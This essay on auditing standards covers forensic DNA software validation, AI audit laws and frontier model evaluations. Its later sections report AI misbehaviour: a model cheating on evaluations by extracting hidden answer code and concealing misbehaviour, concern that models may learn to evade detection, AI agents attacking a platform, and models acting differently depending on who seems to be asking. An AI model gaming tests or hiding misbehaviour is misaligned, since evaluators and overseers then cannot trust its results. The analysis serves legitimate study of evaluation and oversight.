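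Whenever a requirement was ambiguous, the researchers chose the reading most favourable to the laboratory. On that basis, all five sets of tests complied, including three finished before the standard existed, so these laboratories could have met the standard without changing anything they did.

### How an audit can comply and leave the main question open

A court needs to know how often a laboratory's analysts get the wrong answer when they use the software on samples like the one in the case. ASB 018 splits this question between separate provisions. One requires laboratories to "address" the software's accuracy and error rates, and others require them to evaluate the analyst's inputs and "consider" what happens when the estimated number of people whose DNA is in the sample is too high or too low.

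A laboratory can meet the first requirement by testing mixtures it made itself and telling the software how many people's DNA each one contains. It can meet the others by changing that number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. Neither test measures how often the software errs when analysts have to estimate the number themselves. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories both measured error rates using the true number.

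This omission could matter a great deal. In one of the New York reports, analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Some of these mixtures produced false negatives, results that wrongly suggested that someone's DNA was absent from the sample.

Suppose analysts estimate the number wrongly in a share *w* of cases. The overall error rate is then:

overall error rate = (1 − *w*) × error rate with the right number + *w* × error rate with the wrong number

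If the software errs in 1 per cent of cases when given the right number and 20 per cent when given the wrong one (both figures are invented), and *w* is 25/40, the overall error rate is 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 20, or about 13 per cent. A laboratory that tested the software only with the true number would report 1 per cent.

Vague verbs also cause trouble, because a laboratory can "address" error rates without saying what rate would be acceptable. Maryland's report gave false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". One New York report said that the false positives it found were not a failure of the software. None of the five reports used the errors to rule out any type of sample, although setting such limits was a main purpose of the tests.

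Instead, some reports appealed to the analysts' skill. One described certain errors as "recognizable by trained analysts" and said the analysts could correct them, but the laboratory had not tested whether they could. The analysts may well have this skill, but the laboratory used an untested claim about their judgement to excuse errors it had recorded.

These findings concern what the standard allows, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. Jin and colleagues expect around 100 American laboratories to have written such reports, but found only five in the public repository they searched. They also had to infer some of the standard's goals, because the board had not stated them clearly. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, which gives them relevant knowledge but perhaps also a stake in finding fault. The study does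 not show that STRmix is generally unreliable or that a court wrongly convicted anyone because of it.

### Why the critics want more specific criteria

Jin and colleagues, who include two specialists in forensic DNA, ask for more detailed criteria in ASB 018. They want it to specify who must do each task, the minimum work required, and which preliminary steps a laboratory has to complete. If generic criteria usually eroded expertise, one might expect experts to ask for fewer of them.

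They would let each laboratory choose what to aim for, but require it to state its choice in a way that allows it to be proved wrong. They do not want every laboratory to use the same error threshold or test the same mixtures. The last column of this table simplifies the changes their criticisms suggest.

| Requirement in ASB 018 | How a laboratory could comply at present | A more specific requirement |
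|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and error rates | Report the rates and call them expected | State acceptable rates before testing, then say whether the software met them |
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of people | Show that the likelihood ratio rises or falls | Measure error rates using analysts' own estimates |
| Carry out "sufficient" studies | Test a few samples without explaining why they are enough | Justify the number of samples of each type |
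| Test samples that represent real cases | Say that the software is fit for its purpose | List the types of sample the laboratory intends to analyse, and test those |

The vagueness of the word "sufficient" can both help and harm. A statistician might want to test 20 simple DNA mixtures and 200 complicated ones. A fixed minimum of 50 of each would waste work on the simple mixtures and allow too few complicated ones, so the vaguer word lets her design a better test. But it also lets a laboratory test only two mixtures. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for error rates and one New York study tested 40, and neither report explained why its number was enough.

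Vague wording is more likely to protect good judgement when the person applying it has to give reasons to an independent person who understands the work. A BABL AI auditor who accepts interviews as the measure of selection can explain that choice in a published report, and another auditor can dispute it. But an employer that decides Local Law 144 does not apply to its software need not explain the decision publicly, so the vague wording mostly protects the employer.

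DNA analysts also get less feedback than the hospital staff whom Timmermans and Berg studied, who could adapt a resuscitation protocol and soon see how the patient responded. An analyst who gives a court a misleading likelihood ratio may never find out, because in a real case nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the sample. On Kahneman and Klein's account, her casework experience is therefore a weak reason to trust her to spot the software's mistakes. Tests on mixtures with known contributors could supply the missing feedback, but only if she takes part in them.

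More specific criteria would not guarantee good work. A laboratory could state in advance that it would accept a false negative rate of 30 per cent, and then meet that target. But a defence expert could challenge that figure in court, which is much harder when the laboratory has never stated one. Jin and colleagues also want people from outside the laboratories, including defence lawyers, to help write the standard, because laboratories have reason to prefer requirements that fit what they already do.

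ASB 018 may have raised laboratories' standing, much as guidelines did for Dutch insurance physicians, because judges can treat compliance as a sign of quality. A laboratory can gain this advantage without its analysts becoming more skilled or its results more accurate.

### Most proposed audits have yet to become routine

Most ideas for auditing AI systems have not become law or part of a published standard. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system works with its users and other systems. They found 58. Like the team that reviewed the 737 MAX, they worried that checking components separately could miss dangerous interactions.

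Of the 58 documents, 65.5 per cent proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, partly because outsiders could not get access to the data or the model. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the 58 documents set out to assess 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust.

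The review covers only one type of audit, and Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, so it reveals little about the audits that firms sell to employers. But it suggests that AI auditing has few settled practices that generic criteria could displace, whereas Norway's railways had followed their own rules for well over a century when generic safety management arrived.

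Early criteria may determine which specialists the field comes to rely on. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) studies European Union and British laws on online platforms and warns that the "standardising grip of traditional auditors" could crush more ambitious methods that researchers have developed. Those researchers would then lose standing before their methods had become established. This warning is a prediction based on the laws and the early market.

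There is also a good case for standardising early. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that many organisations cannot design their own assessments, and that a common procedure sets consistent expectations and makes systems comparable. They tried their procedure on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The procedure identified problems specific to each system, but the trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility in applying it. They have not yet tested whether systems that do well in these assessments later cause less harm.

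## Rules for auditing frontier AI: who writes the criteria and who judges

Frontier AI systems can do far more than rank job applicants or interpret DNA, so an auditor has many more tests to choose from. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit these systems and what the audits should cover. Virginia asked a legislative commission to study licensing for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

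A government can specify who may audit, which subjects auditors must examine, which tests they run, and what result counts as a pass. None of the main rules and proposals specifies all four.

| Rules | Fixed in advance | Left open | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Risks to assess, steps to follow, reports to send to the regulator | Which tests to run and how much risk to accept | In use; the European Commission gained power to enforce the law behind it in August 2026 |
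| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | The auditor's methods and much of the framework's content | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Qualities the state must look for in a verifier | The verifier's tests, and whether a company hires one | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may carry out AI audits | How they test a system | Signed in September 2026; main work on the register due by December 2027 |
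| California's November report | Baseline standards written by the state | How licensed verifiers turn the standards into tests | Recommendations only |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | All standards for testing | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". Because the accord sets no testing standards, it gives auditors more freedom than any of the other rules do, but it also gives more freedom to the companies that hire them.

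### Europe asks for the state of the art

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

The safety and security chapter names four risks that a developer must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The developer analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable using criteria the developer sets itself, and reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

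The Code also requires tests that are at least "state of the art", which will go out of date more slowly than a list of named tests would. But like "sufficient" in the American standard for DNA software, this wording protects good judgement only if someone who understands the work can challenge the developer's choice of tests. The AI Office receives the developer's reports and could do this if it has enough specialists.

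Developers are also supposed to have independent external evaluators test their models. The Code allows exceptions, for instance when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that would rather avoid external testing may not search thoroughly.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0. The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

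Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft or attack, and governs itself. The Illinois bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

Every year from 2028, an outside auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law's provisions on these frameworks. DLA Piper explains that the auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance, or lack of it, and make recommendations.

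This fits what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, because the law lists the subjects and the company writes most of the content. This approach can penalise a company for making specific promises. Suppose Company A promises to run 20 tests before each release and completes 19, while Company B promises to run "appropriate" tests and completes three. An auditor who only compares the promises with the records will report a failure at Company A and none at Company B. If this happens often, companies will learn to write vague frameworks.

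A better auditor might decide that Company B's framework is too vague to satisfy the law, or recommend that the company run more tests. But she would need to know which tests a careful developer would run, because the law does not specify them.

Skadden notes that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but nobody has yet established any for frontier AI. According to the Transparency Coalition, which contributed to the wording of the Illinois bill, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. The first auditors will therefore probably decide much of what counts as generally accepted standards and best practices. If most of them come from accounting firms, they may rely on the methods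 they already know, as Terzis and colleagues feared would happen with online platforms.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that must be audited. A published report of non-compliance might do more damage, especially if customers or insurers read it.

Laws like this one may change less than they appear to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills on AI failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Some developers may already do what the law requires, as the five DNA laboratories did, but the law would still make it harder for them to stop later.

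### California's changing answer

In 2026, California's legislators and officials considered several options for who should write the criteria. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June, when it would have created a seven-member state commission, including two people from AI businesses, an academic expert on AI safety, the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board.

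The commission would have written two sets of standards and reviewed both at least once a year. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced standards would have recognised systems much safer than the law required.

Legislators removed the commission before they passed the bill. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". Each applicant must propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency then considers whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, can assess the risks of an AI system, and is independent of the companies it examines.

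The specialists therefore choose the tests, and the state decides who counts as a specialist. Downer described a similar practice in aviation, where regulators judged the people who built an aircraft instead of the aircraft itself. The Federal Aviation Administration could look at decades of an engineer's work, but California's agency will have to assess verifiers with short records in a field where experts disagree about which tests are good.

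Other provisions could make verifiers' methods more uniform. The agency must align its criteria with existing professional audit standards where practicable, and a verifier can be suspended for inadequate documentation. A week spent exploring a system's odd behaviour may be harder to document than a fixed set of tests. But the agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Like the pilots who design their own checklists, these specialists could keep out requirements that make no sense in practice.

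No company has to hire a verifier. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system that met a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but does not settle it. Companies may therefore want an audit for legal protection, as some Norwegian companies wanted written procedures.

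AB 1405, a companion law, sets up a register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent. According to the Transparency Coalition, nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. This could keep out firms that sell easy passes, but it could also discourage small research groups if registering is slow or expensive. How many groups it affects will depend on what the state counts as an audit.

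On 18 September, nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months before the date in SB 813, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also asked for expert advice on stronger laws. One idea, described in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), was to have a verifier check companies' safety documents under standards it considered adequate, which would have meant judging the standards as well as the companies.

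The experts answered in November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It recommended that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, according to the Governor of California's summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains.

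This division of labour has a good reason behind it. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, but she has no special authority to decide how much help the public should tolerate, and an elected government is a better judge of that.

In practice, writing the criteria is hard to separate from judging against them. Suppose the state's standard is that a model must not give a novice meaningful help with making a biological weapon. A verifier has to decide whether a second-year biology student is a novice, whether to compare the model's help with a textbook, a search engine or an older model, and how large an improvement is meaningful. Two competent verifiers could make different choices and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. If the state made all these choices itself, the results would be more consistent, but the verifier would only be carrying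 out the state's test.

The recommendations need new legislation, which members could introduce from 7 December. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promising to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut models down, but the quotation does not mention audits.

### Principles first and rules later

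In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues suggest that governments first require developers to follow broad principles, such as making AI systems safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how developers interpret these principles and would urgently hire more people with the skills to do so. As knowledge improved, they would probably replace some principles with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

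Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles can adapt to new risks but cost more to enforce. Their recommendation depends on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

The last assumption is the most debatable, because developers know their own systems best but also lose money when a safety measure delays a product. Principles therefore need a strong regulator from the start, when the regulator is likely to have the fewest experts. A regulator as short of staff as Norway's railway authority was in its early years may accept whatever a company says the principles require.

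GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar problem of timing. Governments that act too soon may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report explains that California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which the government can then verify. One of the report's authors, Tino Cuéllar, is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to CalMatters, so the report is not wholly independent of the companies it discusses.

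Anthropic's position has moved in the direction Schuett and colleagues expected regulation to take. In a 2024 statement quoted by the Assembly committee, the company supported outside testing but doubted that anyone yet knew which standards would be appropriate. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of models above a computing-power threshold. Under his proposal, outside experts would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block models that failed.

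Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his example, but aircraft certification depended heavily on Boeing engineers and followed decades of experience with earlier aircraft. Two more years of work on AI testing may have produced better tests, but a company's change of policy is weak evidence that those tests are good enough for deciding which models people may use.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, want a permanent body to decide when to make such changes. They argue that publishing audit standards is not enough and can do harm, because organisations produce inconsistent standards that nobody follows and that soon go out of date as AI advances. A board would keep revising both the standards and the auditing methods. California's abandoned commission would have done some of this work.

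A board could move faster than a legislature, but whoever controls it would have considerable power over evaluators' work. If large developers supplied most of its technical members, it might approve only tests that their models already passed. A board made up mostly of accountants might prefer tests that leave good records. Evaluators could also divide in the way Freidson described within professions, with a few senior evaluators writing the standards and everyone else complying.

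### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing these companies. It recommends that auditors examine a whole company instead of testing one model at a time, because a model that behaves well in tests may still be dangerous if it is easy to steal or if staff use a more capable version that the company has not released.

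Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, and they say the most advanced developers should aim for the second soon. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the organisation.

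The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any company deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. This would require new technology as well as more access.

An invented example shows why the level matters. Suppose 20 per cent of companies have a serious hidden weakness, and an audit finds such a weakness with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a favourable report, the chance that a company still has a weakness is:

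P(weakness | favourable report) = 0.2(1 − *d*) / [0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8]

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system has a weakness, and an audit finds none. If the audit was shallow and detects only 30 per cent of weaknesses, the chance falls to about 15 per cent. If it was deeper and detects 80 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Both audits could report the same favourable conclusion, so a reader needs to know how deep each one went.

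An assurance level measures how confident auditors can be in their findings, not how safe a company is. Auditors working at the second level might conclude with confidence that a company's practices are terrible. Customers could easily misread the level as a safety grade, particularly if companies advertised it, so auditors would have to state the level and the verdict separately.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to follow a standard process and every report to have a standard structure. But auditors would do more than check the tests a company had already selected. They would choose their own methods, set their own measures and change the scope of an audit if they found something unexpected. Timmermans and Berg saw hospital staff use protocols in a similar way.

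Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to automate their procedures and make them reproducible wherever feasible. That would let auditors monitor systems that change every week and help them notice when an old conclusion no longer holds. But if automated tests are much cheaper than an expert's time, companies may buy many tests and seldom pay for an expert's judgement.

Brundage and colleagues describe keeping standards high as an urgent challenge, so that auditing does not become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American company auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need its own specialists to review auditors' reasoning as well as their paperwork.

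No one has tested whether companies with higher-level audits cause less harm. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work if governments adopted the plan. They have useful experience, but they also have a stake in the outcome, much like the BABL AI staff who described hiring audits as skilled work.

### Safety cases for AI

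In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases for frontier AI. Under this approach, a regulator could set a safety case's main claim and format without choosing the tests.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer might make for a system's safety. The developer might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it to be safe.

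Tests are most useful for the first argument. If skilled people try hard to make a model plan a cyberattack and it fails, that is some evidence that it can't. As models become more capable, this argument will stop working, and developers will have to rely more on the others. It is much harder to test how a capable system will behave when nobody is watching, so judgement will matter more as the stakes increase.

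A safety case would let an evaluator challenge the developer's reasoning instead of only checking test results. But the Nimrod safety case satisfied a requirement while leaving a known fire risk unassessed. A government that adopted safety cases for AI would need someone with the knowledge, time and authority to challenge each argument. If the developer chose that person, she might also need protection from losing future work.

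### Companies choose and pay their evaluators

Much of the support for legal standards comes from people who want to make evaluators more independent. In its report on the two California laws, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, CBS News quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework". Using an outside evaluator solves only part of this problem if the company decides whom to hire, what to show her and whether to invite her back.

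Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can greatly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit evaluator, said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

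METR's investigation of a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a practical example of this dependence. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This does not show that METR softened its findings, and without the free access it might not have been able to investigate so thoroughly. But an evaluator that needs such help has a reason to avoid offending the company that provides it.

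SB 813 allows a verifier to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents direct bribery, but the company can still give its next contract to a more agreeable verifier.

A company that can choose its auditor can look for one who will miss a problem. Suppose each auditor has a 70 per cent chance of finding a certain weakness, independently of the others. If the state assigns one auditor, the chance that that auditor misses it is 30 per cent. If the company can privately hire five auditors and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 per cent. Some New York employers already pay for bias audits and then decline to publish them.

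California's November report suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, which would prevent this kind of shopping. It also recommends letting the state revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or expertise. But officials would have to know each evaluator's strengths, or they might assign a specialist in cyberattacks to assess biological risks. An auditor who relied on the state for work might also hesitate to criticise its standards.

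Rules about access, payment and publication could protect specialist judgement without telling evaluators how to test. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic proposed some rules of this kind in June 2026. An evaluator would receive the company's full risk report and access to its most capable models, and would publish a review stating whether she disagreed with the company's main conclusions. She would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company's conduct. These are generic criteria, since almost anyone could check whether a company had handed over a document, but they would give the evaluator more discretion.

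The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Its collapse may have made other accountants more careful. But Arthur Andersen was an established firm working under accepted standards, and it was punished only after Enron had failed. If an AI audit misses a catastrophic risk, punishing the auditor later will not help the victims.

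### When the legal minimum becomes the target

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, has warned that companies may do only the minimum when the law requires an assessment. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also says that good minimum requirements are hard to write, because it is very difficult to design tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and experts disagree about the main risks and how they might arise. A legal requirement could therefore give a poor test more influence than it deserves.

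The warning is plausible, but the effect of a requirement depends on what companies would do without it. Even a modest requirement is an improvement for a developer that now runs no outside assessments. But a developer that already invites evaluators to investigate whatever worries them might replace that work with a cheaper compulsory audit and become less safe.

When British family doctors were paid for specific kinds of care, the care that earned no payment suffered only slightly. Recorded quality fell much further when Scotland abolished the payments. This is some evidence that removing a minimum standard could be worse than setting an imperfect one, especially for companies, which may have weaker reasons than doctors to do work that nobody requires.

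A regulator might reduce the risk by reserving part of each audit for tests that the auditor chooses after seeing the system. The fixed tests would let outsiders compare companies, and companies would find it harder to prepare for the auditor's own tests. Auditors could record which serious problems they found in each part. If nearly all of them came from the fixed tests, the regulator would have a reason to spend less on the auditors' own tests, but cutting those to save money would be a mistake if they kept finding dangers that the fixed tests missed.

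## Frontier AI tests: what a fixed procedure records and what an evaluator must judge

Anyone who runs a fixed test still has to decide what counts as passing it. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle software tasks that take a person either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

### What a time horizon measures

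METR measures an AI system's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

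An evaluator gives the model tasks of many lengths and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The marking is difficult when the model cheats, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Elsewhere, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

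An invented example shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating | Success rate if cheating is a failure | Success rate without those attempts | Success rate if cheating is a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
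| 32 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 128 hours | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10% | 20% | 60% |

For the same set of attempts by the model, the time horizon is 8 hours if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 32 hours if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and longer than any task in the test if the evaluator counts cheating as success.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol had the same pattern.

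| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

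Each way of scoring cheating can mislead. Counting it as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success equates finding a loophole with the skill the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

METR published all three treatments and said that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, although it already had a rule for this situation and could have reported only the 11.3-hour figure.

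### What a checklist would miss

An auditor with a checklist could tick "time horizon reported" for any of the three figures. The auditor could also tick a stricter item, "standard method followed", for the figure of 11.3 hours. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but would need the safeguards under either of the other two methods.

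METR still had to judge how dangerous the model was. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable approach when the main test fails, but the developer supplied the other scores, and an evaluator who relies on a trend may be slow to recognise a model that departs from it.

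Evaluators also had to interpret bad behaviour. METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some reassurance from how openly it did so, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch these tendencies, it would probably also catch worse ones. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Such models would score better on a checklist that treated fewer incidents as an improvement. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and they do not get that access in an ordinary test before release.

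A checkbox for "independent evaluation" would have a similar problem. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it understood this review to be a check for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

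A better checklist could catch some of this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, lists what a defensible report on this kind of cheating should state, including how many independent runs the evaluator made, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and what rule the evaluator used to decide what counted as an exploit. The report should also state whether the behaviour continued after the evaluator closed the loophole. A generalist could check that a report covers each item, and a specialist could then see whether the result depended on the scoring. But the generalist would still not know which of METR's three figures to believe, if any.

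### A coding test that rejected correct answers

METR's difficulty was with the model's attempts, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported that one of the most widely used coding tests was itself faulty.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. For each one, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code to fix it, without seeing the tests that will check the fix. It passes only if the changed code passes every test. This looks like an ideal generic criterion, because a computer does the marking and the result is the same whoever runs the test.

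OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. They concluded that 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

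In 49 problems the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that differed in some unimportant detail. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In 26 problems the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The other seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

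A model that solved every problem in the set except these 82 would score about 84 per cent. The best reported score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so part of the apparent slowdown may have come from the test.

Some scores were also too high. The problems and their solutions were public, and every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the setting from the software's release notes. Because faulty tests lowered the scores and memorization raised them, the total could look plausible even though both errors were large.

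The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and is little evidence about the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because o3 would usually have passed those.

This episode also shows that expert review can miss faults. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing the bad ones, but the engineers let these 82 through. The later review had more reviewers, who could use a record of the model's failures to see where to look. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of that test's tasks were broken too. A regulator that had written either test into a rule would have needed people able to notice the faults, and a quick way to change the rule.

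### Results that depend on who seems to be asking

Even a sound test may give a different result when a detail that ought not to matter changes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether 23 text and speech models would disclose that they were AI systems. The wording of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in their responses, and the choice of model only 10 to 18 per cent. A standard that fixed one wording would make the models easy to compare but might misrepresent how they respond to ordinary users.

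The user's apparent identity can matter too. Some AI assistants receive the user's email address automatically. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, gave Anthropic's Claude models 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and another quarter were invented people with the same employers. The rest were celebrities and members of the general public. The models did four kinds of task unrelated to the user's identity, such as grading an answer or predicting their own behaviour in a dilemma.

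With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average only 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower. But some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects.

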